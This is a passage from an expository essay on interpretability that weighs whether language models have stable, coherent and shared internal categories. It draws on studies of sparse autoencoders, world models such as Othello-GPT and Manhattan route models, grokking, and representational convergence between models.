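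These figures are much better than Paulo and Belrose's, but the two studies aren't directly comparable because Gerasimov and colleagues used smaller dictionaries and compared only the directions in D. They also found that further training didn't remove the instability, as about 8% of entries were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) argues that no amount of tuning will remove it, because the loss function doesn't enforce the property that the paper's uniqueness theorem requires. The choice of method still matters a lot. When Gerasimov and colleagues used the penalty in the formula above instead of TopK, at a similar level of sparsity, 81% of entries were stable and only 0.3% were unstable, but the dictionary captured 83% of the variation in the activations instead of 89%.

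### Larger dictionaries

Leask and colleagues call a set of features *canonical* if it is unique, complete and atomic, where atomic means that its features don't break down into smaller ones. They used eight dictionaries for the same layer of GPT-2, ranging from 768 to 98,304 entries, and moved entries from larger dictionaries into smaller ones to see whether the smaller ones then reconstructed the activations better.

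Some entries from the larger dictionary helped because they represented something the smaller one lacked. Of the 1,536 entries in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest, including one for the phrase "make sure". Other entries were finer versions of existing ones, which researchers call *feature splitting*. In an earlier case, an entry for base64 text split into three, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters.

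Leask and colleagues tested whether entries are atomic by training a second autoencoder on the entries of a dictionary. It broke the entry for Albert Einstein into components that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. The components of the entry for "rugby" included sports, Ireland and words starting with R. Given the labels of an entry's components, GPT-4o-mini picked the right entry out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

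The components captured only about 55% of the variation among the entries, so "Einstein" may include something they miss. It's also unclear why the model's own categories would have to be atomic. People use both "bird" and "robin", and both categories are their own. The results are strong evidence against a single list at one level of detail, but a working ontology could contain categories at several levels.

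Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, defend the single list. Their argument relies on features varying in strength. If "blue" has strength 1 and "square" has strength 0.5, their sum is (0.75, 0.43). The "blue square" entry points in a different direction, so it can't describe this vector alone. Suppose every activation vector is a sum of at most K "atoms", and the atoms are distinct enough to tell apart and occur in all combinations with freely varying strengths. Peng and colleagues prove that no other dictionary can describe all the vectors exactly using fewer than K entries per vector, and that any dictionary with fewer entries in total must use at least 2K of them for some vectors.

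The theorem assumes that atoms exist, and Peng and colleagues point out that it doesn't prove they do. But the theory predicts that as a dictionary grows, the most common atoms will appear in it first and stay there. It also predicts that a broad category that disappears when it splits will come back once the dictionary has room for both the category and its parts.

They tested this using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the entries in a dictionary of roughly 4,000 had matches in every larger one. Dictionaries trained on different kinds of text shared 26% to 59% of their entries. But some broad categories disappeared at middle sizes and returned at larger ones.

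This is good evidence that at least the common entries don't depend on an arbitrary choice of size. But 70% of 4,000 is about 2,800 entries, or 2% of the largest dictionary, and we don't know how many of the rest would persist. The theorem's assumption that categories combine freely is also hard to meet, since a text about the Golden Gate Bridge is nearly always about a bridge. Another theorem in the paper covers categories nested in this way.

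Even with a perfectly stable dictionary, researchers could agree on the full list of a model's categories and still disagree about which ones a particular sentence activates. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that for some dictionaries, two autoencoders can rebuild the activations equally well while using different entries for the same input. The paper also gives conditions that nearly rule this out, such as requiring entries that occur together to be distinct enough, and presents a more stable autoencoder based on them.

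### Features in untrained networks

An untrained network has learned nothing about the world, so it shouldn't have categories of its own. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers and trained sparse autoencoders on the resulting networks' activations. A language model labeled 100 features from each autoencoder, then used the labels to judge which words activated the features. In the largest model (6.9 billion weights), the labels for the random networks scored about as well as those for the trained one.

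The likely reason is that a random network still gives the same word similar vectors each time it appears. One entry from an untrained network was active on the word "trainers", whether the text was about shoes or people, so it is easy to label. When Heap and colleagues gave each occurrence of a word a fresh random vector, the scores fell to about chance. They also found that entries in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of words, while those in the random models mostly stayed tied to one word or a few. The scores had missed this difference. They claim only that good labels can't show whether autoencoders find more in trained models than in random ones.

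Stability across seeds distinguishes the two cases. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable entries fell sharply, although many of the labels still scored well.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and made part of the autoencoder random. In some versions they froze the entries at their random starting directions, and in others they let them move only a limited distance. The restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for how well labels fitted, and ordinary ones scored 0.90. On a test of causal editing, which checks whether researchers can change one fact about something without changing others, the restricted autoencoders scored 0.73 and the ordinary ones 0.72.

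This is a serious problem for the argument from the Golden Gate Bridge, because good labels and successful interventions were two of its main supports. It doesn't show that the ordinary dictionaries are random, because an entry that must keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction can still have a learned component 0.6 times its length, which is large enough to carry a lot of real information. But researchers need to compare their results with such baselines before they conclude that a category belongs to the model.

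An autoencoder can capture most of the variation in its data and still miss most of the features that produced it. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial 100-dimensional vectors from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Four types of autoencoder each captured about 71% of the variation. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, nearly all common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%.

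### Curves instead of directions

Much of this instability might come from looking for the wrong shape. Karkada and colleagues showed how word statistics can arrange the months in a circle. A circle lies in a plane, where we can describe positions with many different pairs of axes, just as we can draw the grid on a city map north to south or diagonally. If different runs of an autoencoder use different axes, their entries won't match, even though every run has found the same circle.

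Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this. Individual unstable entries rarely reappeared, but as a group they occupied much the same part of activation space in every run. The researchers then made artificial data with 80 features in general positions and 20 confined to a single plane. The autoencoders found the 80 nearly every time, but the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

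In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), Bhalla, Fel and colleagues studied curved structures in Llama 3.1 8B, including those for days, years, colours and temperatures. Moving an activation from Wednesday's position to Thursday's changed the model's output smoothly. The autoencoders divided each curve among many entries. On the curve for years, some entries were active for a particular decade and others for every year with the same last digit. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that the curve is the meaningful unit and that a single entry shows only a small piece of it.

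Goodfire describes a curve in a language model that arranges words by how well they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" through "car" to "wire". A sparse autoencoder spread this curve over more than 20 entries, with labels such as "Words beginning with 'Hor'", the word "correlation" and descriptions of the sides of triangles. Someone who read only the labels would not guess that the model had grouped these words by sound.

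A deflationist would see this as an ideal example of two analysts interpreting the same activations differently. A realist can reply that one interpretation is better and that we can test which. If the curve represents rhyme, moving a word's vector along it should change which words the model produces as rhymes.

### What would make a category the model's own

Stability is a reasonable first requirement for attributing a category to the model. If a category disappears when researchers change the seed, the size of the dictionary or the training text, it probably depends on their choices. A category that belongs to the model should also appear with a different method, such as a probe or a search for curves. Barez and colleagues recommend routinely reporting how stable features are across seeds.

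But a method can be stable for reasons unrelated to the model's categories. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, normally gives the same result every time on the same data. When Peng and colleagues applied it to different kinds of text, most pairs of runs had no directions in common, and the most similar pair shared 15%.

The category should also have a causal effect at ordinary strengths. If a model uses the Golden Gate Bridge feature to recognise the bridge, removing the feature from its activations on a normal prompt should make it worse at questions about that bridge without changing its answers about other bridges. Removing random directions, or entries from a partly random autoencoder, should produce this selective effect less well.

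The hardest test is whether the category predicts errors on new inputs. Suppose the Golden Gate Bridge feature activates strongly on an unusual description of the Brooklyn Bridge. If the label is right, the model has mistaken one bridge for the other, so it should go on to describe the bridge as orange or in San Francisco, and turning the feature down should correct the error. If "famous bridge" is a better label, the model has made no mistake yet, and we have no reason to expect those answers. Researchers could write down what each label predicts before testing new texts. Giulianelli and colleagues did something similar when they traced verb agreement errors to a wrong reading of the subject's number, but they had chosen the category themselves. Nobody appears to have done this systematically for categories that an autoencoder found.

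Egan could accept a successful result and say that a complete description of the computation would predict the same outputs without mentioning bridges. That is true, but we couldn't tell from that description which outputs were mistakes. The label also covers descriptions of the bridge that nobody has tried yet, which is the kind of economy Dennett required of a real pattern. If two labels predicted the same errors equally well on every new input, Dennett's conclusion would be hard to avoid, and there might be no fact about which category was the model's.

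## Whether a model holds one coherent picture or many local rules

An ontology usually covers a whole domain, and its parts have to fit together. A model could have a separate category for the Golden Gate Bridge and still lack an ontology of bridges, if its rules for one kind of sentence contradicted its rules for another. Reference requires much less. Luke, the student who believes that Peano proved Gödel's theorem, still refers to Peano, and a model's state could be about one street in Manhattan even if the model got the neighbouring streets wrong.

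### What a world model has to do

Yildirim and Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, define a world model as a causal abstraction of real things and processes that preserves their structure. People use such models to reason and plan. For example, they can imagine how a ball and a box would move, and so tell that it is easier to balance the ball on the box than the box on the ball. Yildirim and Paul call this worldly knowledge and contrast it with instrumental knowledge, the ability to do tasks well by whatever means. They asked GPT-4 about the ball and the box ten times, and it gave the right answer every time. When they changed the words to "sphere" and "cube", it gave the wrong answer eight times out of ten. GPT-4 is an old model now, but a system that simulated the objects would have given the same answer with either wording.

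This definition allows a world model to be partial. Some researchers also require consistency across the whole domain, or want the model to use the structure when it plans or learns a new task. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, make the demand for consistency precise for domains with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them, such as board games. Let q be a state and s any sequence of moves that leads to it. A model has recovered the domain if, for every q and every s,

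continuations the model accepts after s = continuations that are possible from q

The model must therefore treat two routes to the same position alike, however different they look.

### The Othello board and the rules behind it

The standard example of a world model in a network is Othello-GPT, which Li and colleagues trained only on lists of moves. Players of Othello capture a line of the opponent's discs by trapping it between two of their own. Beckmann and Queloz explain that this makes the game a demanding test, because one move can change the colour of discs in several directions. The training data excluded every game that began with a certain move, about a quarter of the possible games. The model still produced legal moves in these games, so it can't have memorised them.

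Li and colleagues first read the board using small neural networks as probes, which got as few as 1.7% of squares wrong. Linear probes for black and white discs did badly, so the more powerful probes might have been computing the board rather than reading it from the model's activations. This became less plausible when Nanda and colleagues found the directions for "mine" and "yours", because linear probes can read these and the model's predictions depend on them.

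Lin and colleagues (2024) found that the model updates this board using a large collection of narrow rules. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) quotes one: if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then mark B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs". This rule is only a good guess, because the player may have captured discs in another direction, leaving the other discs in row 4 unchanged. Beckmann and Queloz add that some neurons track how far the game has progressed and favour moves that are common late on, such as edge moves.

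These findings are compatible with the earlier ones. The model has a state for each square, and its predictions depend on those states, so it has something like a single picture of the board. But it seems to have no single counterpart to the one rule a person would use for captures in every row, column and diagonal. Its working ontology may include squares and who holds them, but not capture as a general relation.

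### A map of Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied their standard of consistency to routes through Manhattan, whose true map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They built the routes from records of taxi rides and wrote each one as a starting point, a destination and a list of turns. They then trained three transformers to predict the next turn, one on shortest routes, another on shortest routes on maps with slightly altered distances, and a third on random walks.

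All three models nearly always predicted a legal turn, but this is a weak test. Vafa and colleagues imagine a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that hold 1,000 discs each. A program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions without using any information about the board.

They therefore used two stricter tests. The compression test takes two routes that reach the same intersection with the same destination, and checks whether the model accepts the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes two different situations and checks whether the model finds the continuations that are possible in only one of them. A perfect model would score 1 on every measure:

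| Training routes | Legal next turn | Compression | Distinction (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest routes, altered distances | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by the routes that the random-walk model produced. The map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. Occasional errors couldn't explain this, because true routes with random errors added at the same rate gave a much better map.

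The model trained on shortest routes also did poorly with detours, completing only 8% of its journeys validly when the researchers replaced 10% of turns with random legal ones. The model trained on random walks performed well at that level, and still completed 74% of its journeys validly when they replaced three quarters of the turns.

The same tests distinguished two Othello models that had looked equally good. The one trained on random games did well on the tests and handled unexpected moves, while the one trained on championship games did badly at both. GPT-4 solved every three-person seating puzzle when the clues determined the answer, but it scored only 0.21 for compression. When two sets of clues left the same seating arrangements possible, it often accepted different further clues after each set.

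### Losing one's place on a good map

A model can produce impossible routes because its internal map is wrong, or because it loses track of its position on a correct map. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the random-walk model to find out which had happened. They averaged its activations at each intersection and subtracted the overall average, which gave one direction in activation space per intersection. These directions identified 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy. Separate probes predicted which intersection a turn would lead to, and were right 89.2% of the time at intersections they hadn't trained on.

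The researchers then subtracted the direction for the taxi's current intersection from the model's internal representation and added the direction for another one. In 93% of cases, the model chose the turn that led to the destination from the new intersection. With directions for random intersections, it did so in 8%.

The model's mistakes came mostly from interference between the directions for thousands of intersections, which overlap because they lie in a small part of activation space. On long rides that are still far from the destination, the signal for the true intersection weakens and another signal can overtake it. The model then makes a turn that would be legal somewhere else. Strengthening the correct signal throughout raised the share of fully legal rides from 91.5% to 97.3%, success with detours from 63.1% to 71.9%, and the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69.

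This is strong evidence against the original conclusion about the random-walk model, although more than a quarter of the detour rides still failed after the correction. But by the same standard, Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 12.7% and 17.1% of intersections in the models trained on shortest routes. Those models had usable information about the direction of the destination but a poor map, perhaps because training on shortest routes gave them too little exposure to the streets in between.

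### Orbits without gravity

Even a model with a coherent picture might not use it when learning something new. To test this, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million weights on planet positions from 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions in new systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999.

Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits very well, by treating them as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained them with a law that applies far more widely:

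F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where F is the force between a planet and its sun, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues trained their model further on examples of these forces, then used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all. A comparison system that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

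The comparison may be somewhat unfair, because Newton's formula includes the planet's mass, and the model could infer little about that mass from the planet's positions. A heavy planet and a light one follow almost the same orbit around a much heavier sun. But this doesn't explain why three of the five formulas leave out distance, which the model could have computed from the positions. The model might still have had a coherent picture like Kepler's, with ellipses and no forces.

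The researchers infer from their results on Othello that models instead group together positions that allow the same moves. A transformer trained to predict moves was no better than an untrained one at treating identical boards alike when it learned a new task (0.70 against 0.71, where 1 is perfect), and it was worse at telling different boards apart (0.62 against 0.84). When the researchers trained a model to write out the board, its errors often left the set of legal moves unchanged.

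This grouping doesn't rule out a more detailed picture. In the random-walk taxi model, Beckmann and colleagues found that intersections with the same legal turns had similar vectors, but the model could still tell them apart. The similarity even helped, because when the model mistook one intersection for another, the turn it chose was often still legal. Further training on a small set of examples may pick up these groups first, even if the activations also contain the full board or map.

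### How a network learned to add

A single mechanism sometimes replaces many separate answers. Beckmann and Queloz describe a one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues trained in 2023 on addition modulo 113. Totals wrap round as they do on a clock face, so 55 + 71 gives 13 instead of 126. Nanda's team held back some of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums for testing.

The network soon answered all its training sums correctly but did badly on new ones, as we would expect if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training set, its accuracy on new sums jumped to nearly 100%. This delayed jump is called grokking, and the researchers worked out what the network had learned.

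It adds by rotation. It represents each number a as a point on a circle,

(cos 2πka/113, sin 2πka/113)

where k is the number of times that the numbers from 0 to 112 go round the circle. Formulas such as cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B then combine the points for a and b into the point for a + b. The wrapping takes care of itself, because a full turn leads back to the starting point. Finally, the network gives each possible answer c the score

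cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

and adds up the scores for five values of k. Two values are enough to show why it needs more than one. For 55 + 71, with k = 1 and k = 30, some of the scores are:

| Possible answer | k = 1 | k = 30 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 14 | 0.998 | −0.10 | 0.90 |
| 28 | 0.67 | 0.99 | 1.67 |

With k = 1 alone, 14 scores almost as high as 13, and with k = 30 alone, 28 scores almost as high. Only 13, the correct answer, gets the highest score on both circles.

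At various points in training, the researchers disabled either the rotation mechanism or everything else. They found that the network first memorised the sums, then gradually built the rotation mechanism alongside the memorised answers, and finally lost those answers. Accuracy on new sums rose sharply only in the last phase. This rise depended on weight decay, a penalty on large weights that was higher when the network kept both methods. The result shows that training can produce a compact general rule, but only in a tiny network with a single task and strong pressure towards simpler solutions.

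### Three tiers and a mixture of mechanisms

For Beckmann and Queloz, this network has *principled understanding*, the highest of three tiers, which a model reaches when one mechanism accounts for many facts. The lowest tier is *conceptual understanding*, in which a feature connects different descriptions of the same thing, as the Golden Gate Bridge feature does. The middle tier, *state-of-the-world understanding*, connects features into facts, either fixed ones, such as Marie Curie being a physicist, or changing ones, such as the position on an Othello board.

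Models keep their simpler mechanisms when they acquire better ones. Beckmann and Queloz describe large models as a "motley mix" in which mechanisms of very different quality run in parallel. To add 36 and 59, for example, Claude 3.5 combines an estimate of about 92 with separate mechanisms that work out the final digits. When a model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one pathway makes sports in general more likely, while another links Jordan's name to basketball.

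Parallel mechanisms can also conflict. Researchers have found a circuit that handles the logical form of syllogisms correctly, but mechanisms that respond to the content can outweigh it. Models therefore have a general rule but don't follow it reliably, and are less likely to accept a valid argument if its premises are absurd.

A model's general mechanisms may be partly separable from its narrow ones. In a 2025 study, Merullo and colleagues removed weights that mattered only for a few inputs. This impaired recitation and answering questions from memory but left logical reasoning largely intact. Even so, we can't tell from a correct answer which mechanisms produced it.

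### Fractured concepts

Kumar and colleagues suspect that conventional training often breaks a single concept into disconnected pieces that each work only in some contexts. They call such a representation *fractured*. It is also *entangled* if things that should be independent interfere, as when changing the hair colour in a generated image also changes the leaves in the background.

Their main evidence comes from two small networks that draw the same skull. Each network takes the position of a pixel and outputs its colour. One came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by repeatedly choosing the ones they found interesting. The researchers trained the other to reproduce the skull by the usual method of gradually reducing errors. In the Picbreeder network, symmetry appeared in the early layers, and changing one weight could widen the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained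 network, symmetry appeared only at the output, and changing a weight distorted the whole picture.

The two networks give practically the same output for every possible input, so testing their behaviour can't show which one is fractured. But a network that only has to draw one picture gains little from representing symmetry. Kumar and colleagues themselves ask whether a network trained on many skulls would learn symmetry.

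Kumar and colleagues' evidence from language models is mostly behavioural and now old. GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers, but gave ten as the total of three chickens, two ducks and four geese. GPT-4 didn't make this mistake, which could mean that it had one general procedure or that its separate procedures covered more cases. Kumar and colleagues also expected fracture to make models clumsy at the frontiers of knowledge. Models have since solved long-open mathematical problems, which counts against a broad version of that prediction, though their internal mechanisms could still be fractured.

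*Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) compares 13 language models on arithmetic written in digits and in words. Median accuracy was 87.4% with digits, 36.4% with English words and 6.8% with Italian words. The paper also identifies the 1% of units that matter most for each format. On average, about a quarter of the units identified for digits were also identified for English, and about an eighth were also identified for Italian. Models with more overlap between digits and English were more accurate in English, with a correlation of 0.75. This fits the idea that models do better when they can reuse one mechanism, but the correlation doesn't show that reuse causes the higher accuracy.

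*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) finds a more unified picture, in which the most important neurons for arithmetic form a small core that works for symbols, computer code and word problems, while less important neurons are more specific to one format. Both papers could be right if models have a shared core and many local additions. Low overlap can also be misleading, because a search limited to feed-forward neurons can miss attention heads or distributed mechanisms that perform the same operation. *Artificial Unintelligence?* (2026) acknowledges this limitation in its study of circuit reuse in two models with 7 to 8 billion weights.

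Evidence of fracture is clearer in image models. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, tested 46 image models on the step from two to three in pictures of dots, fingers, spheres and handwritten digits. Every model had a consistent direction for this step within each kind of picture, but the direction carried over to another kind in only 46.9% of cases. The more consistent a model's directions were within each kind, the better they tended to carry over, so fracture isn't inevitable. Language models have an advantage because "three fingers" and "the digit three" share the word "three".

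### Human knowledge is patchy too

Someone who knows the way from home to work and from home to the station may be unable to say how to get from work to the station, but we wouldn't conclude that they have no idea of streets. Yildirim and Paul point out that partial knowledge is often enough. We can predict whether a liquid will flow left or right with a rough mental simulation, and we need a finer one only to predict its exact path. They suggest that language models similarly have detailed knowledge of the world only where common tasks in training require it.

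This is a good reply to the claim that an ontology has to be consistent everywhere, since people would fail that test too. It also suggests asking whether a model has an ontology in one domain at a time. The random-walk taxi model can have a working ontology of intersections and streets even if it sometimes mistracks its location, but the case for attributing one to the models trained on shortest routes is much weaker.

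But people can also repair their patchy knowledge. Beckmann and Queloz think people are set apart by their ability to override shortcuts and look for a few principles that explain many facts. Kumar and colleagues compare this to suddenly realising that two maps show the same place. A language model that writes out its reasoning might detect a conflict between two of its answers and correct one of them. But its weights would stay the same, so the conflicting representations would still be there for the next prompt.

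## Whether different models arrive at the same categories

A coherent internal map could still be an accident of one training run. If models with different designs and training data ended up with the same map, a better explanation might be that the map matches the world. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that neural networks "are converging to a shared statistical model of reality", even when their data and training objectives differ. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, and the hypothesis compares training data to the shadows that the prisoners see of things outside.

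### Comparing two models

Huh and colleagues compare two models by checking whether they represent the same inputs as similar. If one model gives "cat" and "dog" similar vectors and "soup" a very different one, the researchers check whether the other model does too. We can't compare the vectors themselves number by number, because the models may have different numbers of dimensions and nothing pairs the dimensions of one with those of the other. To compare a language model with an image model, Huh and colleagues took captioned pictures from Wikipedia and gave the captions to the language model and the pictures to the image model.

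Their main measure is mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. For each input i, let N_A(i) be the k inputs whose vectors lie closest to that of i in model A, and let N_B(i) be the same for model B. The score is the average over all inputs of

|N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, uses all the similarities and not only those between close neighbours. We subtract each model's average vector from all its vectors, then take the dot product of every pair of inputs. This gives a table K for one model and a table L for the other, and

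CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

Suppose that two very simple models each place six words on a line:

| | cat | dog | car | truck | soup | bread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| Model B | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 5 | 6 |

Every word has the same closest neighbour in both models, so the overlap is 1 for k = 1. It falls to 0.5 for k = 2. CKA is only 0.26, because vehicles lie closer to the animals in one model and foods lie closer in the other. Two models can therefore form the same groups but arrange them differently.

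### The trend and its explanation

Huh and colleagues found that the better a language model was at predicting text, the more neighbours it shared with image models. Among 78 image models, those that did well on many tasks also resembled one another more than the weak ones did. But the highest overlap between a language model and an image model was only 0.16. They leave open whether the rest of the gap is noise or a sign of major differences.

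They explain the trend by arguing that pictures and text are both projections of one reality, so a model that captures enough of either should capture the same underlying structure. They also expect convergence because fewer representations are good for many tasks than for one, larger models are more likely to reach the best solution, and networks tend towards simple solutions. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) presents the idea more formally, with a single hidden space that generates every kind of observation and learning that reverses that process.

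For an idealised world, Huh and colleagues can prove that models converge. Suppose that every event produces exactly one picture and one sentence, and that no two events produce the same ones. Some models learn by distinguishing observations that occur close together from observations paired at random. Under suitable conditions, the dot product that such a model gives to observations a and b is, up to a constant,

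log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

where P(a, b) is how often a and b occur near each other. Two pictures occur together exactly as often as the matching sentences do, so a model trained on pictures and one trained on sentences learn the same similarities.

Real pictures and sentences don't match up one to one. No picture can express "I believe in the freedom of speech", and no description of an eclipse includes everything a viewer sees. Huh and colleagues accept this limit, and found that more detailed captions brought language models closer to image models. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that Huh and colleagues never make clear what models converge to, because they describe a probability distribution over events, which isn't a representation that models could come to share. The table of similarities in the proof seems to me a definite enough answer for the idealised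 world, but it leaves the question open for the real world.

### How size inflates similarity

Larger models might also look more alike for reasons that have nothing to do with reality. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two, the width of the vectors and the number of layers.

To see the effect of width, take two models that have nothing in common and run n inputs through both. Let their vectors have d_x and d_y dimensions, each independent of the others and with a variance of 1. We can compute the covariance between every dimension of one model and every dimension of the other. Each covariance is close to zero, but their squares add up on average to

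d_x d_y / (n − 1)

With 1,024 inputs and 1,024 dimensions in each model, the sum is about 1,025. CKA divides by a measure of each model's own variation, but it is still about 0.5 for random vectors of this size. Neighbour overlap is much safer because its chance level is k/(n − 1) regardless of the models' width, or about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs.

Deeper models tend to look more similar by chance because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers to compare, while two 40-layer models have 1,600, and the best of 1,600 chance scores tends to be higher than the best of 144.

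Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling. They pair the pictures with the wrong captions, repeat the whole analysis, including the choice of the best layers, and do this many times. If c is the threshold that chance results exceed only about 5% of the time, a score s becomes

(s − c) / (1 − c)

or zero if s is below c.

They applied this correction to 204 pairs of an image model and a language model. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. More capable language models therefore matched image models more closely in which inputs are neighbours, but further tests showed no such match in how far apart the neighbours are. Gröger and colleagues' revised claim is that models converge on local neighbourhoods, like the pairs in the six-word example. They call it the Aristotelian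 Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student.

### Does the local agreement go deep?

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue that even the local agreement is shallow. A collection of 1,024 pictures may contain only two cars, so each is the other's nearest neighbour in both models. In a collection of millions, an image model may place a car nearest to one photographed from the same angle, while a language model places its caption nearest to one about the same make. When the researchers enlarged the collection from 1,024 to 15 million, the overlap for k = 10 fell from 0.135 to 0.008. It stayed stable only when they increased k with the size of the collection. They also found that the increase in overlap with model ability levels off for recent language models, and that overlap falls when a picture can have several valid captions.

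Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the fall in agreement comes at least partly from a change of scale, since an input's ten nearest neighbors are much closer among 15 million inputs than among 1,024. This is right, but it doesn't answer the objection to a strong version of the hypothesis, because models with identical representations would agree at every scale. Coarse agreement may still be enough if we only want to know whether models separate cars from soups.

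### Is there global agreement after all?

Whether models agree on the overall arrangement is still unsettled. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that Gröger and colleagues changed two things at once by comparing neighbour overlap, which is local and ignores exact distances, with CKA, which is global and depends on them. The paper therefore introduces a global measure that ignores exact distances. For each model, it finds the minimum spanning tree, which is the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs, and then counts the links that two models share. Agreement on this measure remained after calibration and generally grew with the models' ability, but it weakened when the links' lengths also had to match.

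This measure can count agreement that the local measure already found. In the six-word example, Model A's tree has the links cat–dog, dog–car, car–truck, truck–soup and soup–bread. Model B's tree shares three of these five links, but all three join closest neighbours. Shi and colleagues prove that a minimum spanning tree always links each item to its closest neighbour when no two distances are equal. In the image and language models they studied, links between closest neighbours made up about 88% of the shared links.

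Shi and colleagues also challenge the correction that removed the trend in CKA. The chance level of CKA differs between layers and is highest in layers whose vectors vary in many directions. When researchers calibrate the best score over all layers, the threshold follows the highest of these chance levels, even if the best match occurs in a different layer. If a small model scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.20, and a large one scores 0.60 with a threshold of 0.45, the calibrated scores are 0.38 and 0.27, so the large model looks less aligned despite its higher raw score.

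Something like this happened in three of four families of language models. The figures are average rank correlations between a model's size and its best CKA score with image models:

| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, the direction of the trend survived calibration in all four families. This is a good reason to doubt that the correction refuted global convergence, but it isn't strong evidence for global convergence, because LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each and the trend also depended on other choices in the analysis. Calibrating each pair of layers before picking the best also reversed the trend in LLaMA-1, contrary to Shi and colleagues' prediction.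 Scaling the vectors differently reversed the BLOOMZ trend at the middle layer, for both CKA and neighbour overlap.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that we can't assess the hypothesis until we specify what we are comparing and which differences don't count. If we ignore any difference that a linear map can remove, almost any two models may agree on a small sample, but if we require equal distances, models of different widths will generally fail to match. Newman's objection raised a similar problem for matches between a model and the world.

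### Other sources of agreement

Models may also resemble each other because they share an architecture. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that untrained language models had a CKA similarity score of 0.864 with one another, compared with 0.612 for trained ones. It concludes that the similarity left after training is a residue of shared architecture and shared data statistics. The comparison shows that a high score doesn't require learning, but it doesn't establish that conclusion, because training could remove one kind of similarity and create another, and a single score wouldn't distinguish the two.

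Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, offer a possible explanation, based on categories, for why models agree more about which objects are close together than about overall geometry. They propose that each object has a few attributes out of a very long list, and that models represent the object roughly as a weighted sum of directions for those attributes. A robin and a sparrow share many attributes, so every good model puts them close together. But models can weight the attributes differently, which changes the distances between groups.

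They tested the idea with sparse autoencoders. The sparse descriptions of two models' activations usually matched better than the activations themselves. Language models and text-embedding models also agreed more about common words than rare ones, which is expected if scarce data makes representations noisy. These results are the most direct evidence in this section that models share categories rather than just resembling each other vaguely. But they have the same problems as other sparse autoencoder results. The match is in which inputs have similar descriptions, and this doesn't show that either model uses the features that make up those descriptions.

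### Translating without paired examples

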